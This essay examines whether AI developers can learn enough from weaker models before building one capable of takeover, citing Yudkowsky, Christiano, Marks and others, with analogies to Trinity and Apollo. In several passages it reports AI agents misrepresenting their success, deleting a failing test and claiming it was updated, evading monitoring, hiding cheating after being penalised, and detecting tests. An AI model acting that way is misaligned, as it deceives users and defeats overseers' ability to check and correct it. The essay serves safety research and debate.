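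A defender of Bostrom can reply that good behaviour counts as evidence of safety to the extent that a dangerous system would be less likely to show it than a safe one. In the first row of the table, a clean result reduced the chance of misalignment from 50% to 1 in 23,000. In the last row, a clean result left the chance at 50% under the same rule of probability. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience, but the treacherous turn is a specific reason to distrust good behaviour in a test.

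As Hibbard argued, a self-driving car's model of the world is too limited to represent manipulating people, so driving without failures in tests is strong evidence that it will drive safely afterwards. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for a system that can recognise them and has something to gain by passing. Researchers can investigate both conditions, as they have with current models. If Claude's behaviour had stayed the same when they suppressed the signal associated with tests, that would have been evidence against the worry that good behaviour depends on being tested.

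Danaher's objection still applies to anyone who would be equally suspicious whatever these experiments found. It also becomes stronger as the imagined system becomes more capable, because a sufficiently capable system might mislead even the researchers who examine its internal activity. No experiment would then settle the matter, and people would have to rely on their understanding of how the system acquired its aims.

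### Goertzel's objection

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Danaher lists among the leading critics of Bostrom's argument, has a more optimistic objection. He argues that an AI system could have bad values before it had the considerable skill needed to hide them, because deceiving people requires understanding what they expect and keeping a consistent story. The system would therefore reveal its values clumsily while it was still weak, and its developers could correct it.

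Today's models provide some support for this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2% of them the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent was supposed to update a set of software tests, couldn't update one of them, and deleted it. It then told the user that the tests were updated, but anyone who read its reasoning could see that it had noted the deletion there.

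But developers also have to respond correctly when they see a clumsy lie. Kovařík and colleagues describe how OpenAI penalised one of its models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model eventually learned to hide this intention and kept cheating. Developers who train a system until they see no more bad behaviour may have corrected its aims or taught it to hide them, and the results can look the same.

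The clumsy stage may also be short. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice wrote that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most tasks that when an automated grader reported cheating, peralice at first blamed errors in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code, and a less careful reader could have recorded those runs as honest.

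Goertzel's objection is weakest against the version of the treacherous turn in which the system doesn't plan to deceive anyone. The system that wanted to make its sponsor happy behaved well while it was weak because helping the sponsor was the best way to achieve its goal, so developers could have watched it closely from the start and found nothing to correct.

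## How much can be learned from weaker systems

The main objection to the argument about testing is that developers can practice on weaker systems first. They release stronger AI models every few months, and so far people have been able to stop and correct the ones that went wrong. By the time any system could take over, its makers would have spent years finding and fixing faults in its predecessors.

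The objection depends on *transfer*, meaning how much of what people learn from weaker systems holds for stronger ones. Almost everything engineers learn from one taxi applies to another with the same software, but what IBM learned about keeping Deep Blue from blundering helps very little with keeping a chatbot honest. The step from today's models to a superintelligent system lies somewhere between these cases, and people disagree about where.

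### The case for trial and error

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback, made the objection in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his answer to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He expected developers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and non-fatal failures, so that they could use much the same methods as in ordinary research and development. But the essay begins with 19 points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky, and in the discussion below it he put the risk of losing control to misaligned AI nearer to 20% than to 99.99%.

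Christiano argues that the last step would be small, because the first dangerous AI system would be only just strong enough to take over, and developers would already know the systems just below it. Stories about AI takeover often feature a far cleverer system than a takeover would need, and anyone who imagines such a system has to explain how people got safely past all the levels in between. If people did so by aligning the systems at those levels, they would also have their help.

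Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, commented that the phrase "first critical try" downplays what developers can learn from non-critical tries. Like Goertzel, he thought models might start to deceive people before they were any good at it. He also thought companies might have to solve some alignment problems early, since nobody could sell software for running a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things.

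Marks set out his position more fully in 2026, in the discussion under *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can reduce this chance substantially. Researchers can study alignment on those systems, practise controlling models that may not be aligned, and get the systems to do useful research. Meanwhile, people can strengthen the world's defences.

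The remaining risk is *p* × (1 − *q*), where *p* is the chance of a fatal failure mode and *q* is the chance that tests reveal it in time. Preparation could lower *p* and raise *q*. If it lowered *p* from 40% to 20% and raised *q* from 50% to 75%, the remaining risk would fall from 20% to 5%, and a forecaster who ignored the preparation would overestimate the risk by a factor of four.

According to Marks, the value of this preparation depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, whether they prioritize the work and do it well, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones in the respects that matter. A year with a system very similar to the dangerous one might be more useful than ten years with a much less similar one, but neither would help much if the company spent the time on something else.

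### Slow diffusion

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate an argument from their earlier essay. It implies that people will have plenty of time to learn from weaker systems. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and *diffusion*, the process by which people and organisations come to rely on a technology. Methods can improve suddenly, but a hospital still has to change how its staff work and satisfy its regulators.

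Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI on society to take decades, as those of electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. AI may be following a similar course. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

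Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm, and self-driving cars are one of their main examples. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Car makers also learn in a loop, in which better software lets a car drive in harder conditions and the new data improves the software. But they needed more than two decades, because a mistake could kill somebody and so they could expand only a little at a time.

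They also describe a failure that shows why the slow pace is useful. The American company Epic developed a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly predicting the illness from the treatment. Doctors were still making the decisions, which limited the harm a bad prediction could do.

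Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeat that human and organisational change will set the pace more than progress in AI capabilities. They call advanced AI transformative and want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected defence is *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. If they are right that people can build enough of it, more failures will be recoverable and fewer tries will be critical.

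Slow diffusion helps with dangers that grow as more people use AI, but it may not help with a system that is dangerous as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, and they do not try to predict what will follow the more limited AI they have in mind. They also think the risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so the attack did not depend on customers adopting them.

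Christiano disagrees with them about where the danger begins. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he discusses how a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. If that is possible, the time available for learning depends on how fast the laboratories work, not on how slowly institutions such as hospitals buy the technology.

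### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky published his answer to such objections on 4 May 2026. He accepts that people learn from earlier systems but doubts that they will learn enough before the critical try. He writes that the Mars Observer probe might have failed even sooner if NASA had been less experienced, but that "humanity had not learned enough" from earlier probes to get this one to Mars.

Yudkowsky's main example of learning that wasn't enough is the Maginot Line, which the German army bypassed in 1940 through the Ardennes forest. France had carefully applied the lessons of the First World War. The soldiers had air conditioning, and underground railways supplied the forts so that an enemy could not easily cut them off. Yudkowsky thinks the line would easily have held in that earlier war.

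In his view, experience was part of the problem because it gave the generals confidence in false beliefs. A few French war games had suggested that Germany could come through the Ardennes, but the high command disregarded them. This fits Marks's position as well as Yudkowsky's, since the war games revealed the weakness and people failed to act on it.

Yudkowsky then imagines a French official in 1929 who expects the Germans to cross the border one battalion after another, giving France time to learn. He uses the example to answer people who find gradual AI progress reassuring, since a gradual process can still be too fast to correct.

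Some commenters objected to Yudkowsky's history. One, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, wrote that France built the Maginot Line to force the Germans to attack through Belgium, where the French army could meet them in one decisive battle. On this account, the line worked as intended, but the army lost the battle. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds after this correction, because the plan for a decisive battle also came from lessons about earlier wars, but the gap in the fortifications matters less than he suggests.

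Another commenter pointed out that the Germans also had only one chance, and their plan worked. Their success shows that people can sometimes get something new and difficult right without a full-scale rehearsal. But this is weak evidence about AI, because one side nearly always wins a war. A side can win just by making fewer mistakes than its enemy, whereas an engineer building a rocket or an AI system has to meet a fixed standard.

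### Errors that grow and errors that appear suddenly

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and threaten to destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's laws ask for permission to launch. They can cite an enormous number of successful predictions, and there is little evidence against the laws except Mercury's orbit.

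A regulator would have to turn them down because of Mercury, which would seem very unfair to them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could have known to refuse.

However, practice flights at intermediate speeds would have saved these scientists, whose mistake was to jump straight from the speeds of planets to speeds near that of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, a spacecraft has about 0.5% more momentum than Newton's formula gives, and at nine-tenths it has about 2.3 times as much. Engineers who sent small probes at 1%, then 5%, then 10% of the speed of light would have seen the error grow with speed, and somebody would have started looking for a better theory.

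A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives an example in which small steps do not help. Suppose physicists fear that a bomb of a certain power would ignite the atmosphere. They gain nothing by testing a bomb with a tenth of that power, then two-tenths, and so on, because every test would look equally safe until the one that killed everybody. The commenter complains that people who take comfort in gradual AI progress often don't explain how the earlier steps make the later ones safer.

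Suppose the first system able to take over differs from today's models in ten ways that could matter, and each difference has a 5% chance of making the developers' methods fail. If all ten differences arrive at once, the chance that the methods work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they arrive one at a time over ten generations, the chance that none of them causes a failure is still about 60%.

But suppose the first nine differences appear while failures are still recoverable, and developers notice and repair whatever goes wrong. Then only the tenth can be fatal, and the chance of avoiding a fatal failure rises to 95%. This benefit comes entirely from the repairs, so it disappears if the faults stay hidden until the end, or if most of the important differences appear together when a system first gains real power.

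Another commenter lists differences of both kinds. A new model may have a new design or training process, and companies tend to test improvements separately and then combine them in one large model. These differences arise with every generation, so developers can practise dealing with them. But a system that is running a company's research may know that its situation is real, and a large group of AI systems that work and argue together for months may reach conclusions that no model reached in a short test.

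The commenter compares this to running a car in a workshop for a day and then driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow. Developers could give today's models longer assignments to see whether their aims change, so even this difference can be introduced gradually. But they could not give a model real power over them without taking the risk they wanted to study.

### What the discussion settled

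Several commenters on the essay concluded that the two sides disagree about degree. One wrote that the dispute must be about how much of what is learned from the earlier systems applies to the dangerous one, and that the essay contains no argument that could establish this for AI. Marks agreed. He had never denied that there would be critical tries, so an essay clarifying the idea gave him no reason to change his mind.

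Another comment suggests that the two sides disagree about how the chance of success on the real attempt depends on how similar the practice was. The calculation above assumes that each difference has a 5% chance of making the methods fail. If that chance is 1%, the methods have a 90% chance of surviving all ten differences, and if it is 20%, they have an 11% chance. Yudkowsky's defenders say he thinks a single important difference is probably enough for disaster, which implies a figure well above 20%.

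People also disagreed about who has to produce evidence. One commenter cited Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and holds that nothing is truly unique, so people can usually learn at least something from similar cases. On this view, anyone who expects one future step to be unlike all the others needs a specific argument. Yudkowsky considers the argument obvious. He thinks that going from AI that cannot kill everyone to AI that can must change more than moving a probe from a test chamber into space, and that NASA understood space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

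This is a good reason to expect large differences, but it does not show which of them affect alignment, and even a large difference can be harmless. Tetlock's observation supports only the claim that people will learn something, which Yudkowsky already accepts.

One commenter reread *AGI Ruin* to check whether its critics had misrepresented it, and judged Marks's summary accurate and Christiano's mildly exaggerated ("25% strawman"). The commenter found *AGI Ruin* extremely pessimistic about how much information from weaker systems would help with lethal ones.

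### Evidence from one model to the next

Researchers can measure how well findings from one existing model transfer to another, but not yet how well they would transfer to a system that could take over the world. Results between existing models are mixed so far.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed substantially, OpenAI's simulations of a model's release usually predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did. This comparison somewhat favours the simulations, because the previous model's record would do better on behaviours whose frequency stayed the same.

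The tentative experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 is a clearer example. Testing the previous version could have led someone to conclude that telling a model about a test made little difference to its cheating, which would have been wrong for Fable 5.2.

OpenAI's experience with earlier models did not prevent faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company noticed them in time and shelved the model. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did best in Gray Swan's tests for cheating, but those tests measure something different from OpenAI's, so they do not prove that the company corrected the faults. The case still roughly fits Christiano's view, because the failures appeared early enough for developers to respond.

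Satellite failure rates offer some support for Marks's emphasis on similarity. A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay gives figures for cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. Until about 2009, around half of them never made contact after launch or stopped working within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. The commenter attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design, and to parts that had already flown on other satellites. This suggests that builders with a truly new design gained much less from earlier launches.

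Marks also hopes that weaker AI systems will do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small models that anyone can download. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

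This is progress on the kind of work Marks describes, but the result is for small models. To show that the methods transfer, researchers would have to get them to work unchanged on much larger models. The agents also had a measure of each failure, so they could tell whether a change had helped. OpenAI had no such measure when it released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Automated researchers also find it harder to fix a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

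In the interview with Patel, Christiano says he expects better grading, and fixes for models that exploit weak grading, to help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out the rest while they are speeding up AI research.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay lists reasons why that hope might fail. Research that makes AI stronger may be much easier to automate than research that makes it safe, so a company would need great restraint to use its AI researchers mainly for safety. The AI researchers might also have to be highly capable and already well aligned before anyone could rely on their solution, in which case people would have to solve alignment before they could get the AI's help with it. The commenter considers neither reason decisive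 and wants the pessimists to argue the point properly.

### The pace of progress

The time available to learn from each generation of models seems to be shrinking, at least at Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely.

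Suppose researchers need four months to discover, understand and repair a new kind of failure, and models take eight months to advance by a certain amount. The researchers can then complete two rounds of repair before the next advance. If models advance twice as fast, the researchers can complete only one round, unless AI also helps them work twice as fast. The effect of faster AI progress on safety therefore depends on whether repairs speed up as much as model development does.

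Some parts of finding and fixing a fault will not speed up. Waymo released the software with its school-bus fault on 20 August 2025 and detected the first known case 33 days later. Faster engineers could not have shortened that delay, because the fault appeared only when taxis encountered school buses. Similarly, a fault that appears only after an AI system has worked with people for half a year will still take half a year to appear, even if its developers have built two stronger systems by then.

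A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the whole dispute as a comparison between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. France misjudged both speeds, expecting the Germans to advance more slowly and its own troops to arrive sooner than they did. People might fail to correct an AI system in time because it acts faster than they can respond or hides what it is doing.

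METR's figure applies only to well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so general progress may be slower than the figure suggests. But if AI is mainly good at tasks with checkable answers, it will speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than the work of making them safe, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster, while judging whether a system is aligned is much more open-ended.

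Christiano's recent warnings are mostly about the near future. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of Christiano's first Hinton Lecture, given in Toronto in November 2026, in which he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that even an American president could not stop them.

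Christiano has also estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 10% over the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and close to 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). He told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

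These figures are hard to compare with the 20% he gave in 2022, which had no deadline and no such condition, but they suggest that he now thinks the danger is close. They are still consistent with his earlier view that developers can learn a great deal from experiments and failures, since someone can believe that practice is very useful and also that too little time is left for it.

He has also named problems with the practice itself. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that models can notice tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Each round of trial and error could then make a model better at passing tests without making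 it safer.

Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving rapidly, and the companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A pause would give people more time with the systems they already have, the first factor Marks named.

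### Results that would favour each side

Developers could test more directly than they have so far whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Before training a new model, they could write down how often they expect it to misbehave in each of twenty ways, and which of their existing methods they expect to keep working. They could then compare these predictions with the results, and repeat this for each generation of models.

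Christiano and Marks would have a stronger case if the predictions stayed accurate over several generations of models, especially when a model gained an important new ability. Their case would also be stronger if new kinds of failure kept appearing first in weak and obvious forms, or if methods that automated researchers developed on small models worked unchanged on very large ones.

Yudkowsky would have a stronger case if methods that worked on one generation of models repeatedly failed on the next. The most striking evidence for him would be a serious failure that first appeared when a model received real responsibility and that researchers could not find in any earlier model, even when they knew what to look for.

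The important measurement for Narayanan and Kapoor is the delay between when a model can do a task in a laboratory and when organisations trust it to do that task. If this delay stayed at several years while research accelerated, people would have as much time as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A disaster caused by an undeployed model would be strong evidence against their view, because slow adoption would not have prevented it.

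Good results would be less conclusive than bad ones, since they would all come from systems that could not take over. Yudkowsky could accept them all and still expect a system that could take over to behave differently. But he would then have to say what the difference would be, and researchers could try to produce a weaker form of it in a system that people could still switch off.

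## What engineers do when they cannot test the real thing

Practising on weaker systems is one way to prepare for something nobody can safely try. Engineers and physicists have also worked out the result from theory, rehearsed a dangerous task in pieces, and written down their reasons for confidence so that other people could look for flaws in them. Sometimes people have decided not to build the thing at all.

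### The calculation behind Trinity

The first test of an atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945. Some physicists had feared that its heat might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Smaller explosions could not settle the question, so the physicists had to calculate the answer.

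Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a secret August 1946 paper. When air gets hot enough, its nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. Hot electrons in the air also give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that the reaction rate was very high and that all the energy released stayed where it could heat the air. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to the temperatures where the margin was smallest. At that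 scale, another effect would have cooled the air.

The paper still ends by leaving open "some other less simple mode of burning" and calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two other physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a self-spreading explosion in the air or the sea. They found that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

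Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the 1946 paper with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström points out that people went ahead anyway in both cases. The physicists wrote their paper 13 months after the test, not before it as his account suggests. But Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than later ones would be, because it relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

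AI developers can't work out a margin of safety as the physicists did. The physicists had equations for the energy gained and lost, so they could see how wrong their assumptions would have to be to change the answer. OpenAI had only the results of some tests, and no theory lets developers calculate from the numbers inside a model what it would do if it could take over.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

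A calculation gives the chance of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The total risk is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

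Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw. Even if the argument is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is still only one in a thousand.

| | Argument sound | Argument flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe in this case | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
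| Contribution to the total risk | about 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, although Häggström warns that philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

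The chance that an argument has a serious flaw is plausibly one in a thousand or higher. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. An argument can fail in its arithmetic, in its model of the particular situation, or in the general theory behind the model. In March 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the four to eight its designers expected, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients.

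Some arguments about the end of the world have also been flawed. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, they considered whether it could produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety study put the risk below about two in a billion per year. The reasoning took around 30 steps, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

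The study relied on the fact that similar collisions happen naturally in space and have not destroyed the Earth or the stars. This reasoning was flawed because anyone alive to notice this must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their version gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but the physicists who switched the machine on could not have known that.

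Very small risk estimates are therefore suspect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough for such a number to describe the actual risk.

Several independent arguments for safety are much better than one. A study of whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create dangerous black holes used three. First, the black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and we would already know from natural ones whether they were harmful. Third, if both of those arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars would still show that the danger is limited. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a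 billion. As with computer programs that vote on an answer, this gain disappears if the arguments share a mistake.

For a superintelligent system, both unknown terms in the formula would be much larger than in the example. Suppose the developers' safety argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 10%. The risk of catastrophe is then at least 1%, however low the argument's own estimate is.

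Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that worries about tiny probabilities don't apply to AI, because the probabilities people propose are far from tiny. Those probabilities come from expert judgement instead of large trials, but so did the engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

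### Rehearsing the parts

NASA had done better in the 1960s. When it landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, it had never rehearsed a landing in full, but it had rehearsed almost everything else.

Engineers tested the engines on the ground and flew the Saturn V rocket twice without a crew. On the second flight the rocket shook violently and two engines shut down early, and the engineers dealt with the causes before anyone rode in it. Apollo 7 tested the main spacecraft in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 took a crew around the Moon without a lander, and Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit. In May 1969 Apollo 10 flew most of the mission and took the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface before turning back. Robot probes had already shown that the ground would support a landing. The only new steps for the Apollo 11 crew were therefore the last few minutes of the descent,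 the work on the surface and the take-off.

Testing the parts in advance worked because a rocket engine burns the same way whether or not a landing follows. The engineers could learn from a test how a part behaved and rely on it to behave that way later, as long as they also checked how the parts worked together.

Organisations can rehearse much of the work around an AI system in this way. A company can order its own models to halt at an unannounced moment and see whether every copy stops. It can plant fake sabotage to test whether its monitoring detects it, or practise restoring damaged computers from backups. A hospital or a power company can spend a day working without AI.

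OpenAI has built some of what such drills would test. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research in isolated environments, use by staff, and release. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A drill could show whether 35 seconds is fast enough. If 1,000 agents each took one action a second, they could take up to 35,000 more actions after the order.

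But the drill would use models that can't resist. It would show that the switch works and that staff know when to use it, but not whether a much stronger system could get around it. The last 15 kilometres to the Moon correspond to the system's choice to cooperate when it no longer has to, and developers can't come close to that point and then turn back. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, considers it particularly important that AI systems might actively work against people's attempts to learn their motives in safer settings, a problem that engineers planning the Moon landing did not face.

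Rehearsals can also cause harm, so they are a safe substitute for the real thing only if they stay isolated. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in an Apollo cabin during a practice countdown, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test.

### Safety cases for general AI

Engineers can combine calculations and rehearsals in a safety case, the kind of structured argument Waymo writes for its taxis. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal for training its most advanced models, and confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and grants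 that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

A safety case is easiest to write when a model is too weak to do serious harm. Testers can support that claim by checking directly whether the model fails at the tasks an attack would require, provided it isn't failing on purpose. Once a model can do those tasks, its developers have to argue that people could contain it or that it would not try to do harm. That takes evidence about how well their controls would hold against it or about its aims, which is much harder to get.

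In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under strong pressure to let the company continue, and the public would see a dangerous model officially approved. Westover also objects that a safety case about releasing a model doesn't cover other dangers, such as thieves stealing a company's research and using it to build a dangerous model, which could happen even if the company never released one.

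A defender could reply that a rule requiring a convincing case would stop the release if nobody could write one. Häggström likewise thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. But the rule would protect people only if reviewers were willing to reject a bad case, and Westover objects that they probably wouldn't be.

### What a proof can guarantee

Some researchers want stronger evidence than a written argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers produce a guarantee that a computer or an auditor can check. It would have three parts: a mathematical model of how the world responds to the system's actions, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system produces only acceptable outcomes within that model. The proof could cover every situation the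 model describes, whereas testers can try only some of them.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the world as the model describes it. Suppose engineers want to prove that a car will never hit a stationary obstacle. They assume that its sensors can see 50 metres ahead, that it travels at no more than 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), and that it brakes at once, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which is 400 ÷ 16, or 25 metres, so the car stops within the distance its sensors can see. On ice, where it might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres and hits the obstacle. A proof checker would not have caught this, because the mistake was in the assumed braking rate and not in the reasoning.

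A checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors, but the model and the theory can still be wrong. Proofs are still very useful for cars, because engineers can measure how well brakes work on ice and add the results to the model. To write such a proof for a superintelligent system that advised governments, engineers would need a realistic model of society and a complete definition of failure, which neither they nor testers have.

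Proofs are more promising for limited claims. Engineers might prove that a chip will not run a program without a valid key, or that software written by an AI system does exactly what its specification requires. Such proofs could work even if the AI were far more intelligent than the people using it. But someone still has to write the right specification, and the proof guarantees nothing that the specification leaves out.

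### Leaving the untestable system unbuilt

If people can't test a system, calculate its behaviour or prove it safe, they can build something else. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (doing many kinds of task) and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent developers from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans, and to encourage "Tool AI" instead, which could be very capable but would stay under human control. Self-driving taxis would still be allowed, because they lack generality. Other systems kept within these limits would share some of the properties that make cars testable.

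Aguirre's main means of enforcement is a hard cap on the computing power developers may use to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could check compliance through the supply chain and build limits into the chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would receive legal protection. He accepts that humanity might eventually build more independent systems, but wants it to decide deliberately, once it knows how to build them safely.

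The proposal would mean giving up a lot if only fully general, autonomous systems can provide some of AI's benefits. Aguirre thinks tools could deliver most of what people want, including new medicines and faster science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He cites AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first, and he believes AI can be built safely. Anthropic sells general models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't invalidate the concern about other states. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder.

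Enforcement is difficult even if everyone accepts the goal. A customer can easily turn a tool into an agent by writing a short program that carries out whatever a general question-answering model suggests. A cap on computing power also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a dangerous system needs eight times the permitted amount today, and better methods halve the requirement every year, it will fit under the cap in three years unless governments lower the cap.

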